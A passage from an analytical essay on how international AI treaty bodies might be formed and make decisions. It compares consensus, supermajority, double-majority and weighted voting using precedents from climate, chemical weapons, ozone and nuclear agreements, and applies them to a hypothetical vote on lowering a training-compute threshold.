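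American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not produce a joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued their statement on nuclear weapons. It is short and includes no way for either country to check the other's compliance, but it covers a danger that no coalition could remove unless both countries were members.

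### Two states, two vetoes

Even the smallest possible coalition, an agreement between two states, needs unanimity and so gives each member a complete veto. Neither state can outvote the other, because one vote out of two is not a majority. Standing aside doesn't let the other state proceed either, because a treaty that one of the two declines to join has only one member left.

Having fewer vetoes helps only if the states that hold them are willing to agree. If states decide independently, two that are each 60 per cent likely to accept a text will both accept it 36 per cent of the time, while seven that are each 95 per cent likely to accept it will all do so about 70 per cent of the time. In the five-state example, the two states preferring 1 and 9 cannot get beyond 2 on their own, the same limit as all five together.

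Two powers have some advantages over a large conference. They can exchange secrets and concessions that they would not reveal to 190 others, and each can respond directly if the other cheats. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on limits to their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972 without Britain, France and China because their own arsenals were far larger. American and Chinese leaders might similarly agree on limits for frontier AI, but only while no third country could produce comparable models without their help.

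### Objections to acting without the rest

Strict rules may push AI development to countries outside the coalition. Climate policy has the same problem when factories move to places without a carbon price. A company could train a model abroad, and if it published the weights, it could make the rules irrelevant everywhere.

A coalition can reduce this risk by regulating sales as well as training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, covers models that companies offer in the EU, even if they developed them elsewhere. A large market gives companies a reason to comply, and big data centres are slow and expensive to move. But some companies may give up the market instead. Meta withheld a model from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about the EU's rules. Regulating sales also doesn't stop foreign companies from using a model only internally, or criminals from downloading one. A coalition without most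 of the leading developers can therefore protect its own consumers better than it can prevent a global catastrophe.

Another objection is that states left out of the drafting will reject the result. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, for example, was open to countries outside Europe, and many joined, but Russia and China did not. India also stayed out, partly because it had not helped write the convention. Russia then promoted a rival UN convention, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. Rules written early by a few states can therefore lead to two competing systems.

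But waiting for everyone would have left police forces without the first convention for more than 20 years. A coalition can also lower the risk of rejection by publishing its drafts and consulting outsiders before it settles the main terms. The September call for control of frontier AI includes a useful promise that countries in all regions should have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing. Governments may take a safety standard more seriously if their own experts can check the evidence for it.

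The most difficult objection to small coalitions is that founding members will write rules in their own favour and keep them that way. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. New members need the agreement of all existing members. India applied to join in 2016, and China has opposed its admission. A small coalition formed to avoid giving every country a veto can therefore end up giving each of its own members a veto over newcomers.

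In AI, the founders may include companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft could benefit from testing requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford. The Paris Call's signatories also include Hugging Face and Mistral AI, which publish open models, and the text covers both the benefits of open weights and the danger of people removing their safeguards. This mix gives some protection against a text that favours one type of company, but it does not protect countries with no developer among the founders. Regular reviews and expiry dates would help, because founders would then have to win support for renewing a rule instead of just blocking its repeal.

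### How a small coalition becomes a large one

The Montreal Protocol shows how a coalition can grow without giving up its purpose. Gilligan notes that only 29 states and the European Community belonged when the treaty entered into force in 1989, but they consumed 82 per cent of the world's CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with outsiders, so a country that stayed out risked losing its supply. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay these countries' costs. China and India joined within the next two years.

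Four conditions helped, and each has an equivalent in AI:

- **Enough of the activity.** The founders need to include most of the important developers, or control something those developers need.
- **A reason to join.** Outsiders should lose access to something valuable, such as chips, testing tools or customers, if they stay out.
- **Affordable duties.** Poorer states may need money, experts and more time, and states without frontier developers may need fewer obligations.
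- **Open admission.** A state that meets published requirements should be able to join even if one member dislikes it.

The Paris Call best meets the last condition, since any government can endorse it. Some important companies have done so, but neither of the two leading AI powers has, and outsiders lose almost nothing by staying out. More governments may endorse it, but they have little reason to accept stricter duties.

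The UK wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so this could bring in the most important absentees. But the G20 also works by consensus. If the UK asks all G20 members to adopt a common text, any of them can demand weaker wording. Inviting them to sign the existing text instead would let the coalition grow without renegotiating it.

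Before many others join, founders also need to settle how they will change the rules. Nine governments may manage well enough by consensus because they already agree on most things. If they keep that rule and grow to 90, each newcomer gets a veto over every later decision, and a state that joined for the benefits can block any stricter rules.

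## Decision rules for an AI treaty body

The founders of an AI treaty body should settle its voting rule in the treaty itself, because the climate convention shows how hard it is to add one later. The convention's drafters left the rule to the first COP and required the COP to adopt it by consensus. Countries that oppose voting have therefore been able to block the rule for three decades.

Postponing the choice of a decision rule also makes it harder. While states are drafting a treaty, few of them know which votes they would lose, and supporters of voting can offer concessions elsewhere in the text. By the first meeting, the text is finished and can no longer be used for concessions, and states have a better idea of who might outvote them.

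There are several ways to avoid the problem:

- The treaty can contain the voting rule. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention tells its members to seek consensus. If they fail, the chair puts off any vote for 24 hours while they keep trying, and then a two-thirds majority can decide.
- The treaty can contain a provisional rule that applies until the members agree on another. Supporters of consensus would then have to persuade everyone else.
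- Negotiators can keep the usual rule for treaty conferences. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless two-thirds of the states choose a different rule. A powerful state can still make consensus its price for taking part, as the United States did with the Arms Trade Treaty.

A small group may be able to agree unanimously on a voting rule. ITER, a fusion energy project whose members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU, needed unanimity to adopt its weighted voting system, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The EU has about 45 per cent of the votes and no other member has more than about 10 per cent. ITER's members also had a simple basis for the weights, because each pays a known share of the costs. Forethought calls its survey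 a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models, so it is more useful for finding examples than for confirming details.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding AI treaty repeats part of the climate convention's mistake. Article 23 (Council of Europe, 2024) creates a conference of the parties, which must adopt rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty has no voting rule for the meantime and no provision for what happens if the parties miss the deadline.

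The same risk therefore exists, and the parties could already disagree about how many votes the EU gets. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), EU governments decided that the EU should join without its member states and seek 27 votes in the conference. Any other party can veto rules that give the EU 27 votes, and the EU can veto rules that give it only one.

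The others have reason to hesitate. The treaty enters into force three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. If the EU were one of only five parties, it would have 27 of the 31 votes, or 87 per cent, and could win a three-quarters vote alone. If all 21 signatories joined, it would have 27 of 47 votes, or 57 per cent. The EU would still have a simple majority, but would need the votes of five other parties to reach two-thirds.

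If the other parties refuse, the Commission would instead propose letting the 27 member states join alongside the EU, each presumably with its own vote. The other parties would gain little by blocking the 27 votes, which makes a deal more likely. They could also ask for a double majority, so that the EU could not pass a decision without support from a share of the other parties.

Two features make a deadlock less serious than in the climate talks. The conference mainly exchanges information and makes non-binding recommendations. The Council of Europe's explanatory report also defines consensus as a decision without a vote and "in the absence of sustained objection". The word "sustained" suggests that a chair may ask objectors to reconsider, although the report does not specify how long an objection must last. But the parties' reporting duties depend partly on the missing rules of procedure,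 under which the conference has to settle the format of their reports.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty will be harder to amend than the climate convention. An amendment needs approval from the Council's Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party, so a single party can block even a small correction by not accepting it. The explanatory report describes this procedure as mainly for minor technical and procedural changes, with separate protocols for major ones.

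The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports that the EU became the treaty's first party in May 2026. A single objection has already caused trouble for the committee that promotes the treaty. In April the committee admitted 34 organisations as observers, but Türkiye objected to another, the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The committee accepted the objection, then reopened the matter the next day at the Netherlands' request. It could not agree unanimously even on whether to refer the dispute to the Committee of Ministers, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

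### Five decisions that need different rules

An AI treaty body can use different rules for different decisions. Its founders would have to provide for at least five kinds of decision, and a rule that suits one may work badly for another. They could require consensus or a double majority, or allow a supermajority vote as a last resort. They could also give some states more votes than others, or let a proposal take effect unless enough members object.

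| Decision | Consensus | Last-resort supermajority | Double majority | Weighted votes | Adoption unless enough object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the treaty | One state can stop the text | Outvoted states can stay out | Negotiators must first agree on the two groups | Negotiators must first agree on the weights | Unsuitable, because silence is not consent to a treaty |
| Bringing it into force | One slow parliament can delay everyone | A fixed number of ratifications is enough | Needs enough states and enough of the industry | One or two powers may decide | Unsuitable, for the same reason |
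| Amending it | Protects the original bargain, including its mistakes | New duties can pass, often only for states that accept them | Protects AI powers and other states from each other | AI powers could rewrite it for everyone | Could impose duties on a state that missed the deadline |
| Updating technical limits | Old limits survive | Updates can pass over a few objections | Updates need support from some AI powers | AI powers may decide | Updates are quick, and objectors have to find allies |
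| Acting in an emergency | One state can prevent action | Needs a quick meeting | Needs a quick meeting and two majorities | Quick if a few states hold most votes | Action starts at once, and members can stop it later |

A two-thirds vote as a last resort is a reasonable rule for adopting the treaty, because no state has to join a treaty it voted against. The rule for bringing the treaty into force matters more, since it can give states a veto they did not have in the negotiations. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States, China and several others still have not.

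The Kyoto Protocol had a more flexible condition for entry into force. It needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia, which used its position to obtain EU support for joining the World Trade Organization.

A similar condition for AI would depend even more on one country. The United States has acquired 72 per cent of new AI computing power since 2022, so any rule requiring ratification by states that together account for more than 28 per cent of it would give the United States a veto. That may be sensible for limits on frontier training, which other countries may not want to accept if American companies can ignore them. A treaty on reporting accidents could take effect after a fixed number of ratifications.

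Amendments and technical updates should follow separate procedures. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single negative vote defeats an amendment. But a technical change to the convention's annexes takes effect if the executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference can decide by a two-thirds vote. Members used the technical procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's list of controlled chemicals in 2019, just over a year after the first proposal.

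The Rotterdam Convention on dangerous chemicals shows how much the rule for technical updates can matter. The treaty requires consensus to add a chemical to its list. Once a chemical is listed, exporters must respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept it. A few countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan, have blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos since 2006, although the treaty's expert committee recommended it.

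The Stockholm Convention, which bans or restricts chemicals, allows a three-quarters vote as a last resort. In 2015 the parties voted 94 to 2 to ban pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, over India's opposition. The ban would apply to India only if India chose to accept it. The comparison with asbestos is not exact because the industries differ, but the voting rule clearly determined whether one objector could stop an update.

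The Montreal Protocol's double majority is another useful precedent. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. The change binds every member without a new round of ratifications. The members have tightened the limits several times by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped them agree, though the availability of substitutes also made agreement easier.

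An emergency may leave no time for any of these procedures. The head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency after consulting experts, without a vote of member states. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox even though nine experts on his advisory committee opposed it and six supported it. Such a declaration lets him issue only non-binding recommendations, which is probably one reason governments accepted his power to make it alone.

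An AI body's director could have a stronger power for a shorter time. For example, if a newly discovered training method made small models dangerous, the director could order developers to pause certain training runs for 30 days. The treaty would have to specify whether the order ends unless members approve it or continues unless they reject it. A state that dislikes the order would only have to prevent agreement in the first case, but would have to find enough allies to end the order in the second.

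### Forty states and a limit on training compute

Suppose 40 states have joined a treaty that requires outside testing of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Better methods now let developers build equally capable models with a tenth as many operations. The treaty body's experts propose lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. The two leading AI states object, but the other 38 agree.

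In this example, five of the 40 states have frontier developers, including the two objectors. Together, the objectors have 82 per cent of the members' computing power, roughly the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power acquired worldwide since 2022. The table compares their objection with one from two states that have almost no AI industry.

| Rule | The two leading AI states object | Two states with little AI industry object |
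|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Fails | Fails |
| Two-thirds of members as a last resort | Passes, 38 to 2 | Passes, 38 to 2 |
| More than half of the AI states and of the others | Passes, with 3 of 5 and 35 of 35 | Passes, with 5 of 5 and 33 of 35 |
| Two-thirds of the AI states and of the others | Fails, with only 3 of 5 AI states | Passes |
| Two-thirds of votes weighted by computing power | Fails, with 18% | Passes, with nearly 100% |
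| Two-thirds of votes, half shared equally and half by computing power | Fails, with 56.5% | Passes, with about 97% |
| Takes effect unless a third of members object | Takes effect, since 14 would have to object | Takes effect |
| Takes effect unless a third of members, or members with half the computing power, object | Blocked | Takes effect |

Of these rules, only consensus lets two states with little AI industry block the update. Founders can therefore stop giving every state a veto without deciding whether AI powers should keep theirs.

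Whether the update passes over the AI powers' objections depends on details that might look minor during drafting. If two of the five AI states object, the update passes under a double-majority rule that requires support from three of them but fails under one that requires four. If the founders counted only three countries as AI states, the two objectors could block the update under either version of the rule. Negotiators would therefore argue over which countries belong to the group, and the treaty would need a way to change the list as countries gained or lost frontier developers.

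The outcome also depends on whether the two objectors comply with the published result of the vote. If they comply, the lower limit covers every member. If they refuse, it covers only states with 18 per cent of the computing power, and the models most in need of testing are probably outside it. A refusal by the two smaller states would make almost no difference to its coverage.

This is the best argument for giving AI powers some extra protection in votes on training limits. It is a weaker argument for protecting them in votes on accident reports or the body's budget, because the other members could achieve more without them there than on training limits.

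The founders could also change the default outcome. Under most of these rules, a failed vote leaves the limit at 10²⁶, even though models trained below that limit keep improving. The treaty could instead lower the limit automatically each year unless two-thirds of members voted to keep it. The two AI powers would then need 25 allies to stop a reduction. However, both powers would have to accept the schedule when they joined. A fixed schedule could also become too strict or too loose if training methods changed unexpectedly.

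### How published AI proposals would decide

Writers on AI treaties have often paid more attention to what a new body should do than to how it should vote. Wasil and colleagues left it to future research to determine how an international AI institution should make its main decisions. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a UN platform, mandated by the General Assembly, that would set standards, coordinate emergency responses and oversee how states carry out their duties. The passage proposing the platform does not specify a voting rule, although a government would want to know whether other states could outvote it before accepting such oversight.

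*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, since such methods would make any limit on computing power less effective.

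An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and either council member could veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's director-general could change a limit immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

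In the 40-state example, this director-general could lower the limit on the day the experts identified the danger. But if the two objectors were the United States and China, either one could restore the old limit a month later. Those thirty days might still be useful for containing a sudden danger or persuading the council that it was real.

The case for this design is that the two countries could wreck the agreement anyway. Scher and colleagues also argue that consensus would protect the agreement's limits from short-term pressure to relax them. This is a good point about a strict agreement, because when the default is already a ban, a veto helps the state that wants to keep it. But the same rule would make it hard to tighten the limits if the restrictions on research failed and smaller training runs became dangerous.

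The draft gives countries outside the council very little protection. The council could amend the agreement by consensus, and the amendment would take effect without their approval. They could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. Under the climate convention, by contrast, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. A government might reasonably refuse to join an agreement that two other countries could rewrite. More countries could join the council, but each new member would also gain a veto.

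The rule on inspections is harder to defend. Any member could request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret data centre, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

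The chemical weapons rule prevents a suspected state from vetoing a challenge inspection, but it doesn't guarantee that any will happen. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

Scher and colleagues partly compensate by letting the United States and China run their own checks with satellites and intelligence agencies. Any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could also take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. The council would review these actions but need not authorise them first. A deadlocked council could therefore leave its members to choose between doing nothing and acting alone, a dangerous choice for two nuclear powers. An inspection that neither could block would give them another option.

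| Body | Who decides | Usual rule | Urgent or technical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence draft | At first, the United States and China | Consensus | The director-general can change limits for 30 days |
| Council of Europe AI convention | All parties | Not yet in the treaty | No emergency power |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | A board of 35 states | Simple majority, with two-thirds for the budget | The board can report a state to the UN Security Council by majority vote |
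| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | A council of 41 states, and a conference of all members | Two-thirds on matters of substance | Challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the council stop them |
| Commission for the New START nuclear treaty | The United States and Russia | Consensus | No emergency power |

The New START commission is the closest precedent for a two-member council. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia stopped attending its meetings after October 2021, halted inspections and then suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States could not continue the commission's work alone, and voting would not have helped with only two members. A larger council could at least keep inspecting the remaining members if one withdrew.

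If an AI body has a larger council, its members must decide which states sit on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves some board seats for advanced nuclear countries, and its members elect states to the other 22 with regional balance in mind. An AI body could also combine reserved and elected seats without giving any state a veto.

Weighted votes would favour AI powers more openly. Forethought finds them mainly in development banks and organisations that manage commodity trade, where members can base the weights on money or trade. Powerful states join such bodies more readily, but developing countries often resent them. Computing power would be an awkward basis for weights in an AI treaty, because states would gain votes by building more of what the treaty is meant to limit.

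Founders also have to protect less prominent decisions, such as appointments, from a single state's veto. Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization have been able to reject a ruling in a trade dispute only if all of them agree, including the winner, so the losing state cannot block it. But the organisation appoints its appeal judges by consensus, and the United States began blocking appointments in 2017. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals, so a losing state could prevent a final ruling by appealing. An AI body could fail in the same way if one state could block the appointment of its director or inspectors.

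### What climate reformers have tried to change

Climate negotiators have suggested many ways to weaken the universal veto. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the climate convention to allow a three-quarters vote as a last resort. Amendments are among the few things the parties can already put to a vote, so they could in principle correct this design error without consensus.

But the amendment would have bound only the parties that accepted it, so some members of the COP would have agreed to voting and others would not. The parties discussed the proposal for years without adopting it. An AI treaty that left out its voting rule could face the same problem, even if its amendment clause allowed amendments to be adopted by vote.

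Reformers have also suggested a seven-eighths majority, which would reassure states that fear being outvoted. If all 197 votes were cast, a text would need 173, so any 25 states could block it. The EU, with 27 votes, could block it alone. The Antalya pact would have failed under this rule but passed under a three-quarters rule if its recorded objectors had cast their 32 votes against it. A seven-eighths rule would have overcome Bolivia's objection in Cancún and Russia's in Doha if few others had joined them.

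In 2026 Panama demanded simple-majority voting. This would make decisions much easier, but it would revive donors' old fears about money. The G77 has 134 members, or 68 per cent of the votes, so it could win a simple majority or even a two-thirds vote without any developed country. Under a three-quarters rule it would need at least 14 votes from outside the group. The G77 rarely agrees on everything, but a donor would have to consider the possibility that its members would vote together before accepting the rule.

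A more modest option is to adopt a text with a footnote naming the states that disagree. COP2 did something similar in 1996, after ministers issued a declaration calling for legally binding emission targets and Saudi Arabia, Russia, Australia and others objected to all or part of it. The COP took note of the declaration without adopting it and recorded the objections. The declaration still influenced the negotiations that produced binding targets in Kyoto the following year.

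A footnote, like a statement in the official report, works if the objecting state mainly wants to avoid endorsing something. It does not help if that state wants to stop the others from doing it, because the state can refuse the footnote too.

None of these proposals has given the COP a last-resort vote. COP31 deferred its item on decision-making to a later session, and the reforms announced in December kept the consensus requirement. Even after a public failure, the holders of a veto did not give it up within a few weeks. This is strong evidence that the founders of an AI body could obtain a voting rule more easily at the start than later, though it does not show that AI powers would accept one even at the start.

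### What outvoted powers do next

The main objection to voting is that a powerful state can leave the treaty or ignore the decision if it is outvoted. This has happened under treaties on other subjects, but outvoted states have also responded in other ways.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Its rules let members opt out by objecting. Norway objected and continued whaling while remaining a member. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection under American pressure. It left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, although it ended its Antarctic hunts. An opt-out may therefore keep a state in a treaty body without changing its behavior, and a state without one may eventually leave.

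Russia, by contrast, stayed in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons after losing a vote there. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia opposed the decision and disputed the later findings, but leaving would have ended its say over inspections and might have looked like an admission of guilt.

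In July 2025, the United States used an opt-out to reject changes to the World Health Organization's emergency rules. The changes took effect that September for the countries that had not rejected them. The right to opt out was not enough to keep the United States in the organisation, which it left in January 2026 for wider reasons.

An opt-out is most useful when the other states can benefit without the objector. The body loses some information if a small state opts out of a common format for accident reports, but a limit on frontier training may achieve little if the United States opts out of it.

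Scher and colleagues would deter states from leaving by requiring them first to give a year's notice and hand over or disable their large clusters of AI chips. They acknowledge that this requirement might be hard to enforce and mention North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches allowing each to disable the other's chips. A government would need great confidence in the agreement, and in the security of the switches, to accept that.

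A powerful state can also prevent others from outvoting it. In April 2025 a committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan to charge ships for some of their greenhouse gas emissions. The committee planned to adopt it that October, which would have required a two-thirds majority. The plan would then have taken effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, objected.

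Before the October meeting, the United States, which could have been outvoted, threatened countries that supported the plan with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year, which needed only a simple majority. On 17 October the committee agreed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, postponing any decision until at least October 2026.

The threats and other governments' own doubts about the plan probably mattered more than the rule that allowed a simple majority to adjourn. The 49 votes against delay were well short of the two-thirds needed to adopt the plan. With 49 votes in favour, it could have passed only if no more than 24 countries had voted against it, so more than half of those that supported the delay would have had to abstain.

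The shipping vote weakens the case for voting when a major power is willing to punish its opponents. Under consensus, the United States could have blocked the plan by itself. Voting forced it to win over or frighten dozens of governments, which was harder but still possible. It would have similar leverage over an AI body whose members depended on American chips and cloud services.

Founders could reduce this danger, though not remove it. A secret ballot would make it harder to punish individual countries for their votes, but parliaments and voters could not check how their governments had voted. The treaty could also require a two-thirds majority to postpone an urgent safety decision by more than a month. That would stop a narrow majority from using delay to avoid a public vote, but the proposal would still need enough votes to pass.

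A treaty body could also use a veto that weakens with time. Forethought describes an early rule at Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, where the United States held most of the votes. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could meet without any European votes. European members could therefore delay a decision and argue for changes, but could not block it indefinitely.

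An AI body could apply the same idea to its most powerful members. A proposal to lower the training limit might need support from four of the five AI states at first, but only three after 60 days. In the 40-state example, the two objectors would have those 60 days to bargain before the update passed. They could still refuse to comply afterward, so the other 38 states would have good reason to spend that time finding a version at least one objector would accept.
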